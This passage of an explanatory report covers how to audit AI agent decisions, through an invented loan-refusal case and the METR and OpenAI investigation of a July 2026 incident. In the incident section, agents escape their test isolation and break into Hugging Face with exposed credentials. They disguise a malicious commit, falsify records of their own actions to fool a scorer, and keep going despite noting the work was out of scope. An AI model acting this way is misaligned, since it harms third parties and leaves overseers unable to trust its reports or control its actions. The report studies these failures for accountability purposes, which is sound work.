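A mismatch in the last bits may not change any words, and Qin and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as a bug. Their engine, Vosti, gave identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they support this with a machine-checked proof. The guarantee holds only for fixed hardware, compiler and settings. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors can change responses noticeably. The effect is largest in reasoning models, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

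### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic routines, which it hadn't tried hard to speed up, took 42 seconds to finish a batch of work that took 26 seconds in the ordinary mode. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoRun* that such routines can cut a server's output by up to 74%. In one measurement, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally and 88.4 milliseconds with the deterministic routines. Their system keeps the fast routines but processes each prompt alone and pads every later batch to the same size. With it, the step took 32.6 milliseconds.

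One customer's need for exactly repeatable output can also slow down other customers' requests. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request for deterministic output to ten ordinary requests cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports the lowest figure, about 1.8% of added delay, which its developers measured on their own system. These results come from different models, hardware and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

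The lender can't wait for a complaint before making its runs deterministic. Unless the original run on 14 September was also deterministic, nobody can reconstruct the rounding that affected it. With a few hundred applications a day on the lender's own machines, even the slowest of these methods would be practical.

Many disputes don't require an exact repetition, however. An investigator can run an application many times and count how often the agent declines it. Small rounding effects then become part of the randomness being measured, as long as they affect both versions of the application equally. The investigator can ensure this by alternating the two versions instead of running all of one in the morning and all of the other at night.

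### Changing only the postcode

Suppose the investigator runs A-17 exactly as logged 200 times, and the agent declines it 140 times (70%). The investigator then changes only the postcode, to one in the north of the city, and runs it another 200 times. The agent now declines it 90 times (45%). These figures are invented and replace the earlier assumptions about how the agent treats A-17.

The difference is 25 percentage points. Its standard error is

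√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.048

and 1.96 times that is about 9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 16 to 34 points. Chance alone is a poor explanation for a difference that large. Since the investigator changed nothing except the postcode, the postcode affects how likely the agent is to decline this application.

Even without the comparison, the first 200 runs show that the agent's decision can vary when nothing about the applicant has changed, since it didn't decline in 60 of them. The applicant might reasonably object to that inconsistency as well.

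An investigator with no particular suspicion might change one field after another until one appears to affect the decision. Even if none of 20 fields has any effect, 20 independent tests at the 95% confidence level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. An effect found this way needs to be confirmed with a second set of runs.

### From the tendency to one refusal

The applicant received only one decision and wants to know whether it would have been different. An average over 400 runs doesn't show this directly.

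Think of each run as using one set of random numbers, and suppose those numbers and the application together fix the result. Each set then belongs to one of four groups, according to what the agent would do with the real postcode and with the changed one. The experiment shows that 70 sets in 100 lead to a decline with the real postcode and 45 in 100 with the changed one. It doesn't show how the two overlap, because each run used only one of the postcodes. Both of these divisions fit the results:

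| Sets of random numbers, out of 100 | Greatest overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Decline with either postcode | 45 | 15 |
| Decline only with the real postcode | 25 | 55 |
| Decline only with the changed postcode | 0 | 30 |
| Decline with neither | 30 | 0 |

Because the agent declined A-17, its random numbers belong to one of the first two groups, which always add up to 70. The chance that the changed postcode would have prevented the decline is therefore between 25/70 (36%) and 55/70 (79%).

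Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this chance the probability of necessity. Writing p for the rate of declines with the real postcode and q for the rate with the changed one, their general bounds are

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

They prove that narrowing these bounds requires a further assumption. A million reruns would measure the 70% and 45% more precisely, but the range would still be 36% to 79%. With only 200 runs of each version, sampling error could also put the lower bound as low as about 23% and the upper bound as high as about 92%.

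If we assume that moving the applicant to the north never turns an approval or referral into a decline, the third group in the table is empty and the chance is exactly 36%. This kind of assumption is plausible for a medicine that can only help, but harder to defend for a language model, because a new postcode can change the wording of all its written reasoning.

According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often asked whether a suspected cause more than doubles the risk of harm. If it does, the lower bound is above 50%, so the cause more probably than not made the difference. The postcode raises the decline rate from 45% to 70%, a factor of only 1.56. On these invented figures, the applicant can't show that the postcode probably made the difference, and the lender can't show that it probably didn't. For the applicant to succeed, the decline rate with the changed postcode would have to be below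 35%.

The derivation also assumes that the application and random numbers fully determine the result. This isn't quite true, because rounding can vary with the server's load. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) derives bounds for systems in which such an assumption doesn't hold.

### Reusing the original random numbers

If the lender had stored the random numbers behind A-17, the investigator could reuse them with the changed postcode and get one answer instead of a range. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this. In its method, called Gumbel-Max, the software adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is therefore selected with the probability the model gave it. The software saves only the state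 of its random-number generator at each step, which takes a handful of integers, and later regenerates the numbers for the whole vocabulary from that state.

Suppose the agent answers A-17 with one word, either "decline" or "refer". The probabilities of these words are 0.70 and 0.30 with the real postcode, and 0.45 and 0.55 with the changed one. Under Gumbel-Max, any random numbers that gave "refer" with the real postcode will give it again with the changed one, because "refer" has become more likely. If the agent declined A-17, there is a 36% chance that the changed postcode would have prevented the decline, and the stored random numbers show whether it would have.

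The result of a rerun depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose a program draws one number between 0 and 1 and lays the options end to end along that range. With the real postcode, "decline" has probability 0.70, "refer" 0.30 and "approve" zero. With the changed postcode, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. The logged number is 0.20. If the program lists "decline" first, 0.20 means a decline with either postcode. If it lists "approve" first and "decline" second, 0.20 still means a decline with the real postcode but an approval with the changed one. Both orders give each option the same probability, and both are consistent with the logged decline. A log therefore has to record the sampling method as well as the random numbers. Even then, it seems odd for the merits of a complaint to depend on the order in which a programmer listed three options.

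Chatzi and colleagues prefer Gumbel-Max because it tends to keep the original token unless the change makes some other token relatively more likely. They acknowledge Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal's criticism that this property suits only some applications. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a related bias in the method, which always makes the original token more probable than it would be in a fresh run. In the one-word example with the changed postcode, the model declines in 45% of fresh runs but in 64% of runs constrained by the original decline.

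Reusing the random numbers can also be less informative when the answer is long. When Chatzi and colleagues changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve and reused the numbers, the story stayed the same for a few sentences and then took a different course. After two texts diverge, the same number is still used to pick the fiftieth word of each, but the candidate words may be quite different. If the agent writes several paragraphs before deciding on A-17, an auditor may learn little about the final choice by reusing the stored numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer the numbers from the text when the log lacks them. Many sets of numbers fit any given text, so the result is again a probability.

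The same method can reveal an influence that would be hard to see in the log alone. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records, then changed each person's sex and regenerated what followed with the same random numbers. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and most women's incomes stayed the same or rose when they were changed to men. Yet the median incomes of men and women in the original records were equal, so an auditor who compared only those medians would have missed the influence of sex on income.

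### Changing the factor the model called decisive

A replay can also test the agent's own account of its decision. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should judge models by whether their answers to related inputs fit together. In one of their examples, a tester finds the factor presented as decisive in the model's chain of thought, changes that factor in the prompt, and runs the model again. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the model's behavior on both prompts is what its stated reasoning implies. In hint experiments, by contrast, the researcher chooses which factor to change.

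For A-17, the investigator lowers the monthly debt payments from €1,050 to €950, which reduces their share of income to 38%, below the 40% threshold, and runs the application 200 times. If declines fall from 70% to 5%, the debt share mattered a great deal. If they fall only to 66%, the result is compatible with no effect, and the written reason poorly explains why the agent tends to decline such an application.

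Passing this test wouldn't rule out the postcode as a reason, because the agent may respond to both the postcode and the debt. Failing it also wouldn't prove that the debt played no part. The applicant had been in the job for only seven months, and the agent may treat either that or the debt as enough for a decline. If so, removing the debt problem alone would change nothing. The investigator can check this by lengthening the employment as well. If declines disappear only when both facts change, each was enough on its own.

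The test also requires a reason specific enough to predict what the model will decide when a fact changes. "Above the 40% threshold" is specific enough, but "the overall risk profile is weak" could fit almost any pattern of decisions. Pres and colleagues suggest using language models to propose related inputs and judge whether the answers are consistent, but this leads to the same disagreements between judges that Young found with hints.

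Their paper defines the check and connects it to earlier work, including Chen's experiments with hints and Lanham's with altered reasoning, but doesn't report a new trial of it. It also proposes training models to pass such checks, which could make their explanations more accurate. But Pres and colleagues warn that a model might score well on consistency by giving overly cautious answers that avoid contradiction. They also cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training sometimes made a model more likely to agree with its user.

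### Edits that mislead and worlds that have moved on

Changing one field can produce an application that rarely occurs. If few people in the north of the city earn €2,500 a month, the agent may react to the unusual pairing of postcode and income. It may also react to the mismatch between the new postcode and the bank statements, which still list shops in the south. The statements may also reveal the old neighbourhood, so that the edit removes only part of the information the investigator meant to remove. Replacing the postcode with another one from the south is a useful control. If the agent still declines 70% of the time, the act of editing probably didn't cause the fall to 45%. Trying several northern postcodes would show whether the first was unusual.

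The investigator also has to decide what else should change with the postcode. In their census test, Chatzi and colleagues distinguish two effects of a person's sex on income. The direct effect is measured with every other attribute held fixed, while the total effect also includes changes that pass through attributes such as occupation. Rerunning A-17 with only the postcode changed measures the direct effect. If people in the south earn less because they live far from the jobs, and the agent declines low earners, the rerun misses that indirect effect of postcode. Whether the indirect effect should count is a question about fairness that the reruns can't answer.

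Tool calls are a problem when the edit leads the agent to make a call that it didn't make originally. With the northern postcode, it might ask for a property valuation that it never requested in September. The log has no stored answer, and today's valuation may differ from the one it would have received then. The investigator can supply a plausible answer and report that it is invented, or try several to see if the decision depends on it. An agent that negotiates with people is even harder to rerun, because the investigator can't reproduce the reply a person would have given to a different message.

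All these experiments require the original model and the applicant's data. If the vendor has retired the model by the time the complaint arrives, or the lender has erased the data, the decision can't be replayed. Running the application on a successor model would show only how the successor behaves. A lender with its own copy of the weights can keep the model available by archiving them with the serving software. A lender that rents its model could run a standard set of altered applications while the version is still available and log the results, though these would cover typical applications and not A-17 itself.

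### Proving which model ran

So far the investigator has had to trust that "loan-agent 4.1" made the original decision and also took part in the reruns. The lender could substitute a better-behaved model for either. Three methods offer some protection:

- **Repeating the run.** The lender publishes a hash of the model's weights before making any decisions. An outsider who later gets access to the weights checks them against the hash, runs A-17 and compares the output. This requires deterministic inference. In a test of *EigenAI*, all runs gave identical outputs even with other work competing for the same processors.
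- **Hardware attestation.** A chip with a built-in key signs a statement of which software it has loaded. An outsider can check the signature without seeing the weights but has to trust the chip's maker, and the statement has to cover the weights as well as the program.
- **A cryptographic proof of the computation.** This needs neither trusted chips nor access to the weights. Producing one takes far more computation than running the model, which makes it hard to use for every decision of a large model.

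With any of these, an outsider could check the model version in the log instead of relying on the lender's word. None of them would show why the model declined. Two runs may also match without either computing the model's answer. Qin and colleagues give the example of a deterministic engine that returns all zeros for every prompt. The outsider should therefore run the published weights on software from a source other than the lender. Different software may round differently, so the outsider might have to accept a close match instead of an identical one.

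### Looking inside the model during a replay

Rerunning a decision with access to the model's weights allows measurements that logs don't normally contain. Between the prompt and the answer, a model computes intermediate numbers called activations. In activation patching, a researcher copies some activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". If copying activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of" changes the answer to "Italy", the copied activations carried the information about the country.

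For A-17, the investigator could copy activations from a run with the northern postcode into a run with the real one, one layer at a time. If copying one layer's activations at the postcode lowers the probability of a decline from 70% to nearly 45%, the postcode's influence passes through those activations. The investigator could then test whether activations at the same layer and position also respond to details in the bank statements that reveal the neighbourhood. If reruns with edited text establish that the postcode matters, patching can help trace how it affects the decision.

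The copying step tests whether the postcode affects the decision. Detecting the postcode in the activations would prove little, since it was in the prompt and the model may represent it without using it. But mixing two runs can put the model into a state that no real application would produce. The patched run is also evidence about the September refusal only as far as the replay reproduces the original computation. If the agent wrote a different chain of thought in the replay, the investigator is examining a different computation that also ended in a decline.

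Pres and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Belinda Li and others trained a model to explain how changing its activations would affect its output. Such explanations could save an investigator many experiments, but each would be one more stated reason, and the investigator would have to do the patching to check it. A lender that rents a hosted model would have to ask the vendor to run the measurements, and the applicant would have to trust both companies.

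## What logs showed in deployed systems and incident investigations

The logs of everyday products can contain much less than a replay requires. Microsoft's audit log for its assistant Copilot, for example, records who used it, when, and which files it drew on. The log leaves out the text of the question and the answer, which Microsoft stores separately. An administrator can see from this log that Copilot drew on a salary list when responding to an employee, but has to search the other store to find out what the employee asked.

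In August 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Copilot could sometimes summarise a file without the usual record of having accessed it. A hash chain wouldn't have revealed the missing entries, because they were never written. Microsoft fixed the fault that month. Korman wrote that the company had no plans to notify customers, who might therefore have gone on relying on incomplete older logs.

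### A proposed format for agents' logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single log format for AI agents, whatever software they run on. It appears on the website of the IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards, but it is an individual draft, not a standard. The IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, lists no stream, which means the draft had not entered any of the channels through which the organisation's documents become official. Such drafts expire after six months unless a new version replaces them. The second version, from August, expires in February 2027.

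Every record has to contain 12 fields, among them the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. For the content of a decision, the format mostly stores hashes. If the lender in the invented case filled in the optional fields too, its log would hold the following for A-17:

| Item | What the format stores | What a reader would find for A-17 |
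|---|---|---|
| Input | Optional hash | 64 characters to compare with the application, if somebody still has it |
| Output | Type of decision; optional hash | "Reject" and the hash of the agent's output |
| Tool calls | Name of the tool; hashes of the request and the response | That the agent ran a credit check, without the result |
| Rejected options | Optional count | "2" |
| Reasoning | Optional hash | A hash in place of the sentence about debt payments |
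| Retention | At least 12 months recommended for high-risk systems, six for others | The record until September 2027, if the system counts as high-risk |
| Tamper evidence | Required hash chain; optional signatures and outside timestamps | A broken chain if somebody edits the entry and leaves the later hashes alone |

Sharif prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log to protect privacy. Anyone who needs them for debugging has to keep them in a separate system, linked to the log by record number. An auditor who wanted to know why the agent declined A-17 would depend almost entirely on that system. The log alone would show that the agent had evaluated two alternatives, but not that one was a referral. Sharif lists the number of alternatives, the reasoning hash and a confidence score as support for explaining decisions, but they explain little without the original text.

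The format records reasons better when a policy check or a person stops an action. When a policy check blocks an action, the record can list the reasons as codes, such as one for a missing permission. When a person overrides the agent, the record includes the action the agent would have taken and the person's explanation.

The August version adds rules about timing. Under the March version, a company could write its whole log after the event and still comply, even though such a log is no evidence that a check prevented anything. High-risk systems must now write one record before any action that changes something outside the system and another afterwards. The lender would log the decision to decline A-17 before the letter went out, so a crash in between would leave a trace, provided the record had reached the disk. However, the recorder fills in the field that marks a record as written beforehand.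 To check that field, an auditor would need an outside timestamp and the posting system's record of when the letter left.

Above the lowest levels of trust, Sharif also recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write the log. Sharif argues in the draft that this component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". But the lender would run the gateway, and it might have such an incentive when an applicant complains.

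### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 left investigators with much richer records than this format would provide. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got around the barriers. They used login details they found exposed online to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on its production servers and copied private data.

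METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. Two METR employees and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were also supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

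Few disputes about an AI system's motives will come with as much evidence as the investigators had here. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and a copy of the message board. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers.

### What the actions alone suggest

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of one of OpenAI's servers. By matching their records, the two companies could establish who had carried out the attack, but not the agents'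 reasons for it.

The private material that the agents downloaded included files from CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Someone who saw only the downloads would probably conclude that the agents wanted the answers. OpenAI gives a similar account, describing the intrusion as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test and reporting that agents expected Hugging Face to host relevant models, datasets and solutions. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less to them. Either motive would lead an agent to search Hugging Face for material about the test, so the list of downloads fits both, just as the lender's first four decisions fitted both the income rule and the postcode rule.

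A simple theft of answers is less likely because, days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any of their tasks. They didn't submit it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the string.

The agents already had the answer, but they attacked another company instead of using it. This would be baffling without their written reasoning, because their choice depended on a false belief about the scorer that an investigator could hardly have guessed from a list of commands and downloads.

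To compare motives, METR took the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and had a language model label the reasons in their transcripts. One agent could receive several labels:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' records of attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
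| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

METR had no time to check these labels in detail. At least 86 agents must have received both of the first two labels, so the counts are little help in deciding which motive was stronger. In a second classification, by main motive, about 60% of agents sought the scorer and about 30% sought solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR considers the boundary between these groups unclear because an agent could want another agent's transcript to learn how the scorer had judged it. METR's account therefore does differ from OpenAI's, but by less than it first appears.

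Some behaviour supports METR's reading. One coordinating agent had others look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software the agents were supposed to attack. When they found none, it seems to have stopped pursuing the break-in, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. Many other agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know. Investigators therefore can't tell what these agents would have done with anything they learned about the scorer.

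### What the agents wrote

The transcripts leave little doubt that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same problem, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way.

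Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and later became a main coordinator, hoped to find logs of earlier attempts at its task. It reasoned that even logs of failed attempts "could have novel exploration". An investigator looking for a precise plan might have credited this agent with a clearer purpose than it had.

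This text deserves more weight than the single sentence about A-17 for several reasons. The agents were working on long, difficult problems, where models depend more on their written steps. Much of what they wrote counts against them, and nothing suggests that they wrote it for an audience. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. The agents also seemed unconcerned that the scorer might read theirs, and one wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR searched all the transcripts for evidence that agents planned to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none.

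The text may still omit causes that the agents couldn't have reported. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. An agent that wrote "peers doing it" may have been describing a reason that influenced it, expressing a habit from training, or both. One of OpenAI's researchers told METR that training might explain why agents accepted assignments from each other, but the investigation's agreed scope excluded that question.

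The reasoning also changes how some apparent sacrifices look. Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs but give the others information about the scorer. In a log of actions alone, this looks like generosity. One of these agents, which still had a large budget, noted that going ahead "forfeits our chance", then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already spoiled its result by seeing the secret string, so it thought it was giving up very little. METR did find other agents that described their help as altruistic, and cases where agents pressed reluctant ones to go through with an experiment.

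Other transcripts include options that agents considered and dropped. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the other agents for consent, one objected that this would be social engineering, and the agent didn't send the message. A log of completed actions would include the agents' use of stolen login details but not their decision against sending the email, so a reader would miss one of the few limits they observed.

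METR also searched for agents that had considered warning people about the attack. It found between three and six, but none of them gave a warning. One dismissed the idea because reporting the exposed login details wasn't its task. A log of actions alone can't distinguish these agents from ones that never considered a warning.

Hugging Face's own records contained a false statement of purpose. One agent submitted a harmful change to a private code repository and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". METR thinks the agent chose this wording to make the change look harmless. Programmers normally use the description to explain a change, so a reviewer who relied on it would have been misled by a clear written reason.

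### How much of the record was missing

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which came from a search for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much they covered, METR picked 100 messages at random from the message board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages related to the attack and could trace only a quarter of them.

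After METR reported this gap, OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. A simple search for agents that had used the message board was used to select the transcripts. METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and a probable author for six more. It estimates that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it.

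This test, like comparing the lender's log with its refusal letters, works only for events that leave a second record. If an agent attacked Hugging Face without using the main message board, it could be missing from METR's collection, and the random messages would not show this.

The transcripts also lacked the times of individual actions. METR reconstructed them from clock readings that agents happened to see, for example in a website's reply. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but most of these tests fell where clock readings were plentiful, and the worst error was about nine hours. An error of even a few minutes can change which agent appears to have had an idea first. Sharif's format requires a timestamp on every action, which would have made the reconstruction unnecessary.

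Technical resets had erased parts of many transcripts. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed, and considers it unlikely that they altered the board in any important way. METR can't rule that out, because it had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

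### Who read the transcripts

Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves. This took about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

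Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For instance, its summary of the harmful code change did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. In other cases, the analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data or invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found no case where these agents were deliberately deceptive but isn't confident it would have noticed one.

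The count of 97 agents labelled as interested in the scorer therefore depends on the reasoning the agents wrote and another model's interpretation of it. The direct quotations are firmer evidence because the investigators could read them, but the analysis agents selected most of the passages they came from.

Nobody tested the apparent motives by rerunning the agents. METR couldn't query the research model, and OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. With a sealed copy of the test environment, researchers could have told half the agents that the scorer would never see their transcripts. If those agents had submitted the string they already had and left a simulated Hugging Face alone, the experiment would have shown that the belief about the scorer was a cause of the attack. Without such an experiment, that belief is a well-supported explanation, but one based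 on reading what the agents wrote.

### Falsified records

METR reports that agents falsified some recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small trials and easy to recognise. More thorough falsification might be impossible to detect from a transcript, but if it had occurred, METR would expect to have also seen some attempts of intermediate quality.

In these transcripts, the agents had tampered with the record of their actions but, as far as METR could tell, not with their reasoning. Investigators usually treat recorded actions as stronger evidence than stated reasons. Sealing the transcripts with hashes would not have exposed the tampering. An investigator needs records from another source, such as Hugging Face's servers or the message board, to establish what an affected agent did.

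The known cases of falsification only slightly weaken the conclusion about motive. If seven of the 100 labelled agents had falsified some of their actions and an investigator discarded all seven, at least 90 of the remaining 93 would still have the label for interest in the scorer. The investigator could not do a similar calculation for undetected falsifications.

In every case where METR found the agents giving a reason for the falsification, they wanted to deceive a scorer that they wrongly believed would check their work. They often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid detection by people. Its searches could have missed a few clearer cases.

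### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI was the subject of the investigation and controlled access to the evidence. It chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify this because they can't see what OpenAI removed.

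The limits on quotation matter particularly for questions of motive. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR marks words in several of the paraphrases whose meaning it wasn't sure of. Those words can be what distinguishes stating a plan from only considering an idea, and outsiders can't compare the paraphrases with the originals.

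The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the report about the agents' apparent goals, but much less about why OpenAI's training produced agents that would act on them.

METR took no payment apart from the free credits. It says it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents, and that this worry affected some decisions as it drafted the report and negotiated redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. A sceptic could reasonably reply that an investigator who hopes to be invited again has a reason to be lenient, even if it doesn't intend to be.

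METR needed OpenAI's consent to see any of this material, and OpenAI responded to criticism of the early data by supplying more. The investigators discovered the falsified records only on their third visit, so a report based on the original two days would have missed them. OpenAI's report and METR's aren't fully independent, because both rely on data that OpenAI collected and METR's findings informed OpenAI's analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

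### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools had noticed related behaviour well before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | A month later, agents gained administrator access to the server they were using as a message board |
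| 27 June | A tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found signs that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July; agents set up a new message board the next day |
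| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual account activity on internal systems | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended |

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the monitoring system raised an alert. People read it and identified the test and the message board behind it, but wrongly judged that the test could continue. According to OpenAI, even after the response of 5 July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have led to an earlier response.

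The agents' reasoning during the attack contained much plainer warnings than a network alert. Hundreds of agents took part, and some wrote openly that what they were doing was out of scope, but nobody at OpenAI intervened at the time. Investigators found those passages weeks later. OpenAI now plans to monitor chains of thought as part of its oversight of research systems. It had run these tests without the safeguards on its commercial products, which it maintains would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

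## What the law requires to be recorded and explained

METR's investigators could read OpenAI's transcripts only because OpenAI agreed to show them. A lender has little reason to be as open with an applicant it has turned down, so the applicant depends on the law. The law can impose two separate duties, and a lender can fulfil one while breaching the other. A duty to record requires an organisation to keep logs, mainly for its own monitoring and for regulators, while a duty to explain requires it to tell the affected person something about the decision.

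### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its logging duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists some of these systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so a loan agent like the one in the invented case would normally count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires such systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support monitoring after it goes on the market, and let the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These logs must cover the start and end of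 each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 lists no specific fields for a loan agent's logs and doesn't mention rejected options or written reasons.

Article 12 does not require hash chains, blockchains or any other form of tamper evidence. A vendor that sells a hash-chained log as an Article 12 requirement is wrong, although the log may still be worth having.

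Two other articles determine who keeps the logs. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A lender that built its own agent would be both provider and deployer.

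The six-month minimum is short for a credit dispute. A lender that kept record A-17 only that long could delete it in March 2027, leaving nothing for an applicant who complained that April to consult. Other laws can lengthen or shorten the period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation those rules require, and data protection law may require earlier deletion.

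Articles 12, 19 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force and postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. These are the dates as amended:

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
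|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | A system that can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keeping the logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| Article 86 | Deployer | An explanation for the affected person | 2 August 2026, though with little effect yet for older systems |

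So none of the three logging duties applied to A-17 on 14 September 2026. They may never apply to loan-agent 4.1, because under the amended Article 111, a private company's high-risk system that was in use before the new date is subject to them only if its design changes significantly after that date.

### An unfinished standard

Providers will look to technical standards for the detail that Article 12 lacks. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, and that a draft European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) page gives 30 May 2027 as the companion's publication date, about six months before the logging duties start. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows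 the standard is presumed to comply with the law.

*prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025), the version of the international standard that went to a vote in November 2025, requires a provider to decide which events to log based on their relevance to managing the system's risks, and to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. The documentation must also cover privacy constraints, the precision of timestamps, and what happens when the log runs out of space. The last of these would have to address entries lost without any intent to hide them.

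The draft requires much less on tamper evidence. Organisations must identify their own requirements for protecting the log's integrity. The draft lists checking that nobody has altered the data among the things that logging "can include", and prescribes no method for it.

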